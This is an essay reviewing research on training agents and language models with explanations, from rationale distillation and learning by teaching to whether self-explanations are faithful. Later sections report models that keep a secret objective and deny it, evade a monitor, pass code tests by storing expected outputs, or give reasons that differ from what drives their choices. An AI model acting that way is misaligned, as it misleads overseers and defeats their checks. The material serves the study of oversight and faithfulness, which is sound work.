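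Andreas and colleagues applied the same search to an agent that digs for treasure. In each task, the treasure lies at a fixed offset from some landmark, but the agent doesn't know which landmark or offset. It draws 100 instructions of the kind people write, follows each for about ten episodes, keeps the one that earns the most reward and then practises further. It quickly did better than an agent that had trained on the same tasks without language. The sentences determine what the agent tries, which an extra output can't do, although the experiment didn't include an agent with an extra output for comparison.

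The correct description isn't always the best input. On shapes, the 2017 model scored 78 per cent when it received the correct description, 8 points more than with its own. On the validation tasks for word editing, it scored 75 per cent with people's descriptions, 5 points less than with its own best candidates, though some of those people had written that they had no idea what the rule was.

### Agents that receive explanations from other agents

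Explanations can speed up learning for an agent that only receives them, if they tell it what to do. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022), trained agents produce short lists of key moments, each with a situation, the action taken and an estimate of future reward. These lists are closer to instructions than to concept-grounded explanations. When a new agent encounters a situation similar to one on the list, it takes the listed action and uses the listed estimate.

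In two grid worlds, new agents given a list from the best fully trained agent could solve the task after about 250 episodes, a quarter of the original training time. In another task, where a car has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb a hill, agents with a list improved faster and earned more on average over 50 runs. However, the best agent with a list did about as well as the best agent without one. The lists made agents more likely to find a strategy that another agent had already found.

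Lists from partly trained agents still sped up learning in the grid worlds, but they usually lowered the final score. The entries stayed fixed, so a bad action in the list remained part of the new agent's behaviour. An incorrect explanation used as a training target can also do harm by teaching the agent the wrong features, but it never directly determines the agent's action.

Blakeman and Mareschal did not test the lists as targets. They also had the best original agent write the lists, so comparing the average new agent with the average original one partly measures the benefit of choosing the best agent. To check whether the lists' content mattered, they gave other agents random selections from the same agent's memories. These selections worked almost as well as the lists in the grid worlds, but much worse on the hill.

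### A rule that fits these results

Most of these findings fit a rule based on two conditions: whether the agent could work out the explanation from what it observes, and whether the explanation will still be available after training.

| | Agent could work it out | Agent could not work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Available after training | Input if accurate and stable, output if noisy or likely to mislead in new conditions | Input |
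| Not available after training | Output | Neither |

Lab test results for pneumonia belong in the lower left, because a patient's history partly predicts them but a doctor doesn't have them in time. The hidden feature belongs in the upper right if the agent has had no chance to experiment. An output also has to require features the policy needs and train the layers the policy uses. When an explanation is both output and input, the agent must predict it before reading it.

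The rule needs another condition to account for the odd-one-out result. The property explanations were accurate and available during training, so they qualified as inputs under the rule, but providing them that way did not help. The networks in the prediction tasks received the correct answer for every example, which is enough to teach a network how to use an extra input, but an agent that rarely earns a reward may never learn to use one. Inputs should therefore work better for agents that already understand language, or that learn from demonstrations instead of reward.

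The rule also covers only performance. A person who needs to correct an agent's decisions while it is running has to use explanations as some form of input, such as a concept bottleneck, even if producing them as an extra output would give a higher score.

### An experiment to settle the rest

The evidence for agents comes from one comparison with three runs per input condition. Most of the other evidence comes from networks that classify images or predict numbers. A better experiment would use the same agent, the same set of rooms and the same program to write the sentences for every group that uses them. Four groups would each use the sentences in a different way, as a target, an input, a bottleneck or a trigger for extra reward, and a fifth would train without them.

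Each group would need its own search for a good learning rate, since the original agents needed different ones with and without explanations. Each group would also need more runs. If the standard deviation of scores between runs is 2.2 points, as it was for the original two-dimensional agents without explanations, the difference between two groups' mean scores has a standard error of 1.8 points with three runs per group and 1.0 with ten.

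The researchers would then test every agent in familiar and new rooms, with and without the correct sentences. For the bottleneck agent, supplying the sentences would mean replacing its own concept values with the true ones. The target and reward agents cannot read sentences, so their scores should not change. Comparing the input agents' scores with and without sentences would distinguish between possible causes of the original failure. If they do well only with sentences, they learned to depend on information that may have been missing from the original test. If they do badly in both cases, they did not learn to read the sentences from reward.

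## Whether the gain comes from explaining or from the extra information

Explanations could help agents because of the extra information they contain, rather than because of the act of explaining. For example, one test question for language models is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster. A rationale, as language-model researchers call the explanation of an answer, supplements the correct answer with the facts that throwing depends on strength and that bodybuilders have more of it. Any model trained on the rationale benefits from its writer's knowledge. On the sceptical view, training on explanations is just training on richer data. If so, the gain should disappear when a model already has the information, and it should remain after any change to the text that preserves the information.

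Selection is another possible source of gain. If a model writes many explanations and training keeps only those that pass some test, the model may improve because of the test. Improvement should be attributed to generating explanations only if neither the extra information nor selection can account for it. The best controls for these alternatives come from work on language models, because researchers can easily scramble, shorten or move the text a model trains on.

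### When the model lacks the information

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which the explanations supply exactly the information the model needs. Each example is a list of 20 integers, and the model has to decide whether one integer appears more often than another. The first integer identifies one of 500 sets of instructions about which integers to compare, and an explanation states those instructions. A search model finds explanations from similar examples, and the main model takes them as input before it answers.

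With 5,000 training examples, the model's accuracy rose from about 62 per cent without explanations to more than 98 per cent with them. Ten times as many examples without explanations raised accuracy only to 87 per cent. The model read explanations but never produced any, so the gain came entirely from the extra information.

The form of the information also mattered. Accuracy was only about 75 per cent when the explanation listed just the two integers to compare and left out a decoy pair that the full version included. Nothing marked the two integers as an instruction rather than more of the list, though the shorter explanation looks clearer to a person.

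On three collections of real language tasks, the same method brought no statistically significant gain. One was e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With the full training set, accuracy rose from 91.1 to 91.4 per cent, well within the margin of error. Hase and Bansal suggest that a pretrained model may already contain the information in an explanation, or be able to infer it. They list other possible causes, such as a search that fails to find relevant explanations, and their experiments don't show which one applies.

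### The same rationales in two arrangements

The earlier studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed had also found no gain from using explanations as targets, but Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) did find one in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. They had PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, write rationales, then trained a 220-million-parameter model on them. A tag in front of each question indicated whether the small model should produce the answer or the rationale. At test time it produced only answers. This is the extra-output design, with two tags instead of two heads.

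In another version, the model wrote its rationale and then its answer as a single text. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ANLI is a harder test of the same kind as e-SNLI, CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale, then answer, as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
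| Rationale and answer as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Both arrangements use the same rationales, but on ANLI the model that explained itself before every answer gained nothing, while the other gained 6 points. The difference therefore can't come only from the amount of information in the training text, but it doesn't support the case for explaining.

Other results also fit the sceptical view that the gain comes from the extra information. When a smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, wrote the rationales instead of PaLM, the gain fell from 6.0 points to 4.6 on ANLI and from 2.9 to 0.4 on SVAMP, presumably because its rationales contained less useful information.

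With rationales, the small model needed only about 69,000 e-SNLI questions, an eighth of the dataset, to beat the same model trained on just the answers to all 549,000. But each question with a rationale gave the model more information. An answer with three options conveys at most 1.6 bits, whereas each rationale is a passage of text from a model more than 2,000 times larger.

### Moving and scrambling the rationale

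In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested which parts of a rationale help a smaller model learn. They used a model with 7 billion parameters to write rationales for three multiple-choice tests, then trained three smaller models on the questions, answers and rationales. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of GPT-2, the oldest of the three smaller models.

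| Text added to the answer in training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Rationale before the answer | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Rationale after the answer | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Scrambled rationale before the answer | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Scrambled rationale after the answer | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| 15 key tokens after the answer | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
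| 15 words similar to the answer, after it | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

A language model writes from left to right, so text that follows the answer can't influence it. Training with the rationale after the answer still worked better than training with it before the answer, for every model on every test. The gain can't come from reasoning while answering, so it must come from how training on the rationale changes the network.

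Scrambling the tokens of a rationale placed after the answer lowered GPT-2's score by at most 1.4 points. This rules out learning to follow an argument, or even to write a sentence, as the source of the gain. The useful text also need not be an explanation in Lampinen and colleagues' sense, because scrambled words don't describe a relationship between a situation and an action.

Scrambling removes less than it seems to. The average rationale has about 36 tokens. If a model knew exactly which 36 different tokens to expect but nothing about their order, its average loss per token would be

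ln(36!)/36 ≈ 2.7

Guessing blindly from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give a loss of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8. A real model starts lower because it has learned which words are common, but it can still improve a great deal by learning which words belong with which question. To predict "strength" and "throw" after a question about a nerd and a bodybuilder, the network needs features that link the two people to the task. The random sentences that failed in the odd-one-out rooms lacked this kind of link because each could have come from any possible room.

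When Wadhwa and colleagues masked most of a rationale that followed the answer, the gain disappeared even though the text was as long as before, so length alone is not enough to produce it. Words similar to the answer also brought almost no gain, so general relatedness isn't enough either.

The key tokens were the 15 in each rationale that most affected a trained model's answer, by a gradient-based measure. They worked about as well as the full text. Words that people judged necessary for answering worked less well, at 67.1 per cent on QuaRel against 71.3, so the tokens that help the network are similar but not identical to the words a person would give as the reason.

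The model trained on scrambled rationales before the answer scored only 32.9 on QuaRel, where guessing between the two options would score 50 per cent. This suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Models trained on heavily masked rationales before the answer often filled their output with mask symbols. The low scores may therefore reflect a failure to reach an answer rather than the value of coherent reasoning.

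Extra computation explains at most part of the gain. Putting meaningless tokens before the answer helped GPT-2 somewhat, though it didn't help the robots. GPT-2's benefit levelled off at about 11 tokens and never matched the benefit from real rationales.

All three models had at most about 2 billion parameters, and every test was multiple choice. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so a score near 70 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points. The finding that scrambled and intact rationales work about equally well is convincing mainly because it recurs across models and tests.

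### How far random words can go

A later experiment replaced explanations with words that had less and less to do with the task. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations from 1 to 5 on how natural, complete and relevant the replies were. They also trained some versions on explanations of the ratings. They tested only the ratings, which improved with explanation training in all 18 combinations of data and quality. On 500 conversations that two experts had rated identically, training on explanations cut the average squared error for naturalness by a third, from 0.0175 to 0.0117.

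Random dictionary words helped little, and on several datasets they did no better than no explanation. Random words drawn from the explanations of all conversations gave part of the gain. Random words drawn only from explanations of conversations with the same rating gave somewhat more, and the real explanations did best.

Shah and colleagues attribute the benefit of random words to regularisation. Models trained without explanations often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while models trained with them did not. Text with no reasoning in it can therefore provide some of the gain from explanations. The rest depends on which words appear and how they fit the conversation, as the information view predicts. Explanations of the rater's confidence worked about as well as explanations of the rating itself, so the kind of reason mattered little.

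These results differ from Wang's on household tasks, where random tokens worked at least as well as correct targets. Shah and colleagues used explanations as targets rather than observations, and their training method also differed, so neither result refutes the other.

### Language models that teach

In all these experiments, someone other than the learner wrote the explanations. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, came closer to testing for a Protégé effect. They tried three ways a language model might improve by teaching other models.

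One method uses students to choose among the teacher's answers. The teacher solves a maths problem 256 times, and each solution becomes a worked example for a student model. The student attempts three variants of the problem with different numbers, three times each, and the share it gets right is the solution's score s_i. The teacher then gives the answer a with the highest total:

S(a) = Σ s_i, summed over the solutions that reach answer a

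Majority voting is the same formula with every s_i set to 1. If 150 solutions reach the answer 12 and 106 reach 15, voting picks 12. But if students score 30 per cent after reading the first group and 80 per cent after the second, the totals are 45 and 84.8, and the teacher answers 15.

GPT-4o was the teacher and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the student. On 181 problems, a single attempt at each scored 87.8 per cent, majority voting scored 91.7 per cent, and choosing answers by student scores reached 96.7 per cent. Voting is the fair comparison because it draws on the same 256 solutions, so the students' results added 5 points, or nine problems. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain, since the method still beat voting over 256 solutions when it used only 24.

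But marking the students' work requires the correct answers to the variants, which majority voting never uses. A solution that works for three versions of a problem will usually work for the original, so the method adds useful information as well as a student. The largest improvement, from 64.6 to 82.9 per cent, came when Llama 3 8B taught itself, so a separate student isn't necessary. The teacher's parameters also stayed the same throughout, so although it gave better answers, it would be no more able to solve the next problem than before.

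Only one of the methods changes the teacher. Llama 3 8B wrote 32 solutions to each of 1,564 problems, and each solution was scored half on correctness and half on student performance. Training then made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring solution of a pair. On 500 test problems, the original model scored 29.0 per cent. Training on correctness alone raised this to 30.4 per cent, and adding the student scores raised it to 32.2 per cent.

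Both trained versions learned from solutions the model had written and differ only in how the researchers ranked those solutions, so the extra 1.8 points measure the effect of the ranking. Correctness alone would rank two correct solutions as equal, but student scores can separate them. If the student, another copy of the same model, scores 100 per cent after one solution and 30 per cent after the other, the solutions' combined scores are 1.0 and 0.65, which is far enough apart for training to use the pair. The gain is small, at nine problems out of 500, and could be chance.

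In the remaining method, the teacher writes eight worked examples for a task such as spotting false political statements. It sees which questions the students got wrong, considers how the examples misled them, and rewrites the examples. The teacher then uses the revised examples itself. After five rounds, Llama 3 70B reached an F1 score of 67.1 out of 100 when it had taught three models, itself included, and 64.0 when it had taught only itself. The teacher explained and revised in both cases, so the 3-point difference comes from the feedback. Ning and colleagues suggest that teaching several models helps more because different models make more varied mistakes.

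### Teachers trained on their students' results

In later work, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Sherpa*) trained a teacher with 8 billion parameters to tutor a weaker model in maths. The teacher first solves the problem privately, then gives hints over several turns without revealing the answer. Its reward is the student's accuracy after the lesson minus its accuracy without one. The simulated students respond only to particular kinds of help, such as a comparison of two approaches, so the teacher has to find out which kind works for each student.

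Before this training, students scored 48.6 per cent after a lesson, and afterwards they scored 69.0 per cent. The teacher's own score on a separate test of problem solving rose only from 92.1 to 93.2 per cent. The teacher got slightly better at correcting mistakes but worse at locating them, where its score fell from 37.1 to 30.3 per cent.

A Protégé effect would have improved the teacher's own understanding of maths, and there is little sign of that here. But the test was not sensitive, because at 92 per cent the teacher had little room to improve, and Xu and colleagues had removed training problems that it couldn't solve. A better test would give the teacher problems at the edge of its ability, as was the case for the children who used Betty's Brain.

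How much a student learns depends partly on which explanations it is trained on. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a teacher that already had the solution to each problem wrote 16 explanations of it. The researchers ranked these by a reward, built 16 training sets from the ranks, and trained a separate student on each set. A set's rank correlated with its student's performance, with a coefficient above 0.89. Every set had the same teacher, problems and solutions, so the students' gains from higher-ranked sets came from the selection of explanations. The experiment didn't measure whether the teacher also improved.

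Explanations from a better-informed source can also help a model more than its own. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) compared small models that wrote their own explanations before answering with the same models when they read a larger model's explanations. Reading the larger model's explanations raised accuracy. Its explanations of some questions also helped the small models with later questions that came without any, while deliberately misleading explanations could lower accuracy to chance. Any benefit the small models lost by not writing their own explanations was smaller than the gain from better information.

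### What is left for generating

None of these experiments isolates the benefit of generating explanations during training. A model trained on supplied rationales predicts each word from the correct words before it, without writing any text itself. The robots that trained to predict their reasoning gained more than those that only read it, but the reasoning they predicted was also supplied. Models that write their own explanations, such as Light and colleagues' programming model, also receive feedback on their attempts. Nobody trained a comparison model on explanations that another model had written from the same feedback.

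For a neural network, there is a limit to what such a comparison could find. A simple training step changes the parameters θ to

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ, x, e)

where x is the question, e is the explanation, η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The formula has no term for who wrote e. If two identical copies of a model train on the same explanation, they end up the same, even if only one of them wrote it.

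Writing its own explanations can therefore help a model learn only if those explanations make better training text than someone else's. They might, because a model's own phrasing is already probable to it, so training would focus less on changing its style and more on the content. To test this, researchers could have two equally able models explain the same problems, discard the incorrect explanations, and train each model on its own explanations or the other's. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on explanations built around their own predictions, but it measures whether the explanations are faithful, not whether the answers improve.

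The effect of generating an explanation is easier to isolate while a model is answering a question, because each word it writes can affect the next. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared models that commented on their own wrong answers with models that just tried again. Repeated attempts explained a large share of the improvement, and self-written feedback did not consistently beat retrying alone. Feedback added the most beyond retrying when it came from good outside teachers.

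The cleanest test is *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), in which language models sat a graduate economics exam. Asking for an explanation, which adds no facts about the problem, raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points (standard error 1.6). Many models explained their answers without being asked, so the request raised the share of responses with an explanation only from 58.3 to 92.8 per cent. If the request helped only by prompting those extra explanations, each one raised the chance of a correct answer by about 18 points (6.2 divided by 0.345). This gain could come from the additional computation as well as from explaining, and it involves no learning. An irrelevant detail in the question lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and asking for an explanation did not reduce that loss.

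## Whether a learned explanation describes the agent that gives it

Language models can learn about as much from scrambled rationales as from intact ones, so text can help an agent learn without accurately describing that agent. This matters when people use explanations to predict what an agent will do, as when someone checks a robot's stated reasons before letting it work alone. If the robot gives the right reason but acts on another, the explanation makes a flawed policy look sound.

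### An agent that names stripes and chooses by colour

Suppose each training room contains one object with a unique texture, striped in some rooms and dotted in others, and this object is also the only red one. The explanation head learns to output "because it is striped" or "because it is dotted", while the policy head learns to move the agent to whatever is red. The agent earns every reward and predicts every word of the explanation, so both terms of the loss L_task + λ·L_explanation are as low as they can be, and training never corrects the mismatch between the explanation and the policy.

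Changing one feature at a time exposes an agent that says it chooses objects by their stripes but actually chooses red ones. If someone repaints a red striped object blue and keeps the stripes, an agent that chooses by stripes will still walk to it, but this one won't. If someone instead removes the stripes and leaves the object red, this agent will still walk to it, though its explanation implies that it shouldn't. Both tests are necessary. An agent that accepts either red or stripes would pass the first and fail the second.

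The test relies on the principle, stated in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), that an explanation is faithful if reading it makes the model's answers to similar inputs easier to predict. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes using the test as a reward. The model earns the reward if its explanation mentions a factor that flips the decision when changed, or omits one that doesn't. The agent in the example would earn no reward for either feature, because its explanation omits colour, which flips its decision, and mentions stripes, which don't.

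The two heads can agree without such a reward, as they mostly did when Lampinen and colleagues separated colour, shape and texture. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) compares the features that drive a language model's decision with those its explanation emphasises, and finds that how closely they match is largely unrelated to accuracy. Admoni also has a language model summarise a reinforcement learner's behaviour over many episodes. Users strongly preferred these summaries to demonstrations, but Admoni warns that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations grow more abstract and fluent.

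### Targets that describe the model

The program in the odd-one-out rooms writes sentences about the task. Researchers can instead test a model and train it to report the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for three aspects of language models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing interpretability methods to establish the right answers.

One aspect was what an internal feature responds to, such as the names of cities. An automated procedure produced the reference descriptions by looking for the text that best predicts when a feature is active. Another was the effect of replacing some of the model's internal values. For example, the researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", inserted values from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. The last was the effect of a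 hint, such as "Hint: B", on the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers recorded whether the answer changed when they removed the hint.

The table shows the percentage of explanations from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, that were entirely correct. To count as entirely correct, an explanation had to state both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

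| Change to explain | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing internal values | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Qwen3-8B explained itself better than Llama-3.1-8B did, but only after training. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6 per cent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had balanced the questions so that about half of the answers changed.

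The results for internal features suggest that the advantage comes from the explainer being similar to the model it explains, not from being the same model. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on the same features, but two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.0 and 77.1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to translate between the two models' internal values. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better when its internal values resemble those of the model it explains.

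A trained model may predict the effect of a hint by working out its answer without the hint. A copy of Qwen3-8B would then be right about Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B, asked about Qwen3-8B, would tend to give its own answer. Such predictions would still help an overseer who wants to know what the model would do, but they are weaker evidence that the model can observe its own reasoning.

The researchers trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which they kept fixed. Training changes the copy, so its explanations may describe the original better than they describe the copy.

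### When behaviour changes after the explanations are written

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which of the two a trained model describes. Suppose the original Qwen3-8B answers A when a question includes "Hint: A" and B when it does not. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. The researchers collected many such explanations and trained the model on them with the loss

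L = L_explanation + λ·L_behaviour

L_behaviour penalises the model when its answer probabilities differ from the original model's. This slows changes in behaviour but does not prevent them. After training, the model might answer B with or without the hint. To describe its current behaviour, it would then have to explain that the hint does not change its answer. If it still explains that the hint changes its answer, it is repeating its training data.

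The model usually described its current behaviour rather than the original model's. On hint questions where the two called for different explanations, it gave the one that fit its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time. Across all the hint questions, its explanations matched its current behaviour about 88 per cent of the time and the original model's 78.5 per cent. In a second task, the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit and explained whether changing the system prompt's framing would alter its verdict. In a third, it explained whether a user's stated role affected its decision to refuse a request. Where the explanations differed, it gave the one that fit its current behaviour 82 per cent of the time in the second task and 63 per cent in the third.

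The new behaviour might simply have been easier to explain. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain that behaviour, and the copy also scored 78.5 per cent.

Researchers replaced internal values at many points in the network and measured the effects on the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the trained model, compared with 0.20 in the original model. They suggest that the explanation reuses the computation that produces the answer, so a change in one carries over to the other.

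The model could also explain behaviour that it had learned separately. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions, such as which label a "sorvian crystal" receives, without training it to explain those answers. Its explanations were right for 90.5 per cent of these questions and 79.8 per cent of new nonsense questions. A model without the nonsense training could predict this behaviour only at chance level.

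### Conditions under which this fails

The effect disappears when the loss does not penalise changes in behaviour. Training on explanations alone changed many of the model's answers. During training, its answers to a question with and without the hint both matched the original model's only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent with the penalty. Without the penalty, the explanations described the original model better than the current one.

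Guo and colleagues propose that the training explanations must stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. In one experiment, they rewrote the explanations at every step so that a chosen share matched that behaviour and the rest were wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70 per cent matched, but the model's explanations became inaccurate when 60 per cent or less did.

This threshold did not hold in another experiment, where the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour. Those explanations agreed with explanations of the original Qwen3-8B in only 53 per cent of cases, yet the trained Qwen3-8B still described itself better than it described either original model, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88 to 69 per cent. The rewriting experiment used random errors and a learning rate five times higher, which may account for the difference.

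The effect also depended on LoRA rank and learning rate. LoRA adjusts a model through small added matrices whose capacity depends on their rank. The effect was absent at ranks up to 80 and appeared from 96. It was also absent at the lowest learning rate. At the highest learning rates, it grew stronger even as the model moved far from its original behaviour. The researchers' hypothesis predicts the opposite, and they call this an open problem.

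The method also needs behaviour that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, it can learn to answer "would not change" every time. The study trained each model on a single task and had it explain its answers by filling in a fixed template, so the results don't show that it could explain an arbitrary decision.

Researchers dispute whether such abilities amount to introspection. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that one's training data alone cannot supply, and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that such access isn't enough, because a model can use its internal states without representing them as its own. They also show that some apparent successes don't require access. In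 one earlier test, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states, but a simple classifier that received only the input words predicted them equally well. The experiments in *Can LLMs Introspect?* cover models without special training in explaining themselves. A correct prediction is useful to an overseer however the model arrives at it, but a model that predicts its answer by working it out again can report what it would do without knowing why.

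### Admitting misbehaviour without stopping it

Confession training teaches a model to admit what it has done wrong. OpenAI studied it in *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions* (2025). In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model trained to admit small errors would also admit serious ones. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each answered once correctly and once incorrectly. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

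They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When questioned, the original model always denied having one. The trained model reliably admitted it and almost never confessed to an objective it didn't have, so its answers could be used to detect secret objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. But it was no less likely than the original to carry out the secret objective or to evade a monitoring system.

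The secret objective was in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report what it had read. A habit learned in training is harder to report because the instructions don't contain it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tests a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned, such as giving harmful advice on one topic. The add-on detected all seven behaviours tested, while an earlier method missed some. The add-on also reported behaviours the model didn't have about half as often as the earlier method did.

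Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found a similar gap between admitting an influence and resisting it. They added cues to questions, such as the user's own opinion, and trained models to write reasoning from which a second model could predict what they would answer if the cue were removed. On one dataset, the share of cue-influenced answers that a monitor could identify from the reasoning rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent.

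One question was whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and the user thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The method is designed to let the model defer to the user, as long as it says so. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points.

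A model can learn to report one kind of influence and still leave out another. The training worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a label marking it as incorrect. For these cues, a score that combines detection with avoiding false alarms rose only from 53 to 57 per cent, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 per cent for cues that favoured an answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a comparable result for models that repair faulty code. Some learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table instead of fixing the program. Training for faithfulness did not stop this, but it made the models much more likely to mention the trick in their reasoning, where a monitor could catch it.

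### Agents that learn from reward

Reward can improve an agent's stated reasons without making them more faithful. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, for instance to correct a wrong fact. Rewarding correct decisions raised the share of stated reasons that named the right kind of problem from 37.8 to 42.5 per cent. Adding a bonus for faithfulness raised the share to 47.4 per cent. But the researchers found no clear gain in how much the reasoning influenced the decision.

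The bonus had a flaw. The reward was

r = correct × (1 + 0.3·dep)

where correct is 1 for a right decision and 0 otherwise, and dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision. Without any reasoning, this model speaks up almost every time. Cutting the text short can therefore change the decision by disrupting the format, whatever the text was about. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more decisions. A policy could thus earn the bonus by depending on the presence of text rather than its content. The same problem can affect a feature-change test in the four-object room. If someone repaints an object in a colour the agent has never seen, the agent may react to the novelty, so the tester should use familiar colours.

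The policy that made the best decisions gave no reasons. It scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that weights speaking and staying silent equally, while the original model scored 0.54 when it reasoned first.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The model's planned paths often improved even where its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether each step of a driving policy's reasoning fits the scene, the other steps and the planned path, and used the results as an extra reward.

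On German roads, 61.4 per cent of plans passed every check with this reward, compared with 43.4 per cent when the reward concerned only the path. The average path error was about 4 per cent higher. Google's Gemini supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and graded the final results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's standards. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could pass every check and still compute its path without using the reasoning.

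A feature-change test added hazards such as a falling cyclist to 66 road scenes. The policy trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.5 per cent) for the policy trained on paths alone. These numbers are too small to establish that consistency made the policy safer.

### Whether a useful explanation has to be faithful

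There is a good argument that explanations used for training should describe the task correctly, even if that makes them unfaithful to the learner. Early in training, the agent in the example chooses by colour, so a faithful explanation would be "because it is red". Learning to predict that sentence would strengthen the colour features that misled the agent. "Because it is striped" is false about the agent at that point, but it points to what the agent still has to learn.

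An overseer needs the agent to perform well and also needs to know what it will do when conditions change. Good performance in familiar conditions doesn't show this. The overseer also can't assume that a cue the agent acknowledges actually influenced it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found almost no correlation, across 30 cases, between whether a model acknowledged a cue and a measure of the cue's causal effect. The sample was small and selective, so the paper leaves open whether the two are related.

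Explaining the task and explaining the agent's own choices require different training targets, but one agent could learn both. Developers could first train it to predict explanations of the task. They could then change features one at a time, record how its choices respond, and train a separate output to report the results, while penalising changes in the agent's behaviour. A simulator can easily change features such as an object's colour. The language-model results suggest that such reports might stay accurate as the agent changes, but this may not hold for an agent that starts from random parameters. Developers can skip the second stage if nobody will read the explanations.
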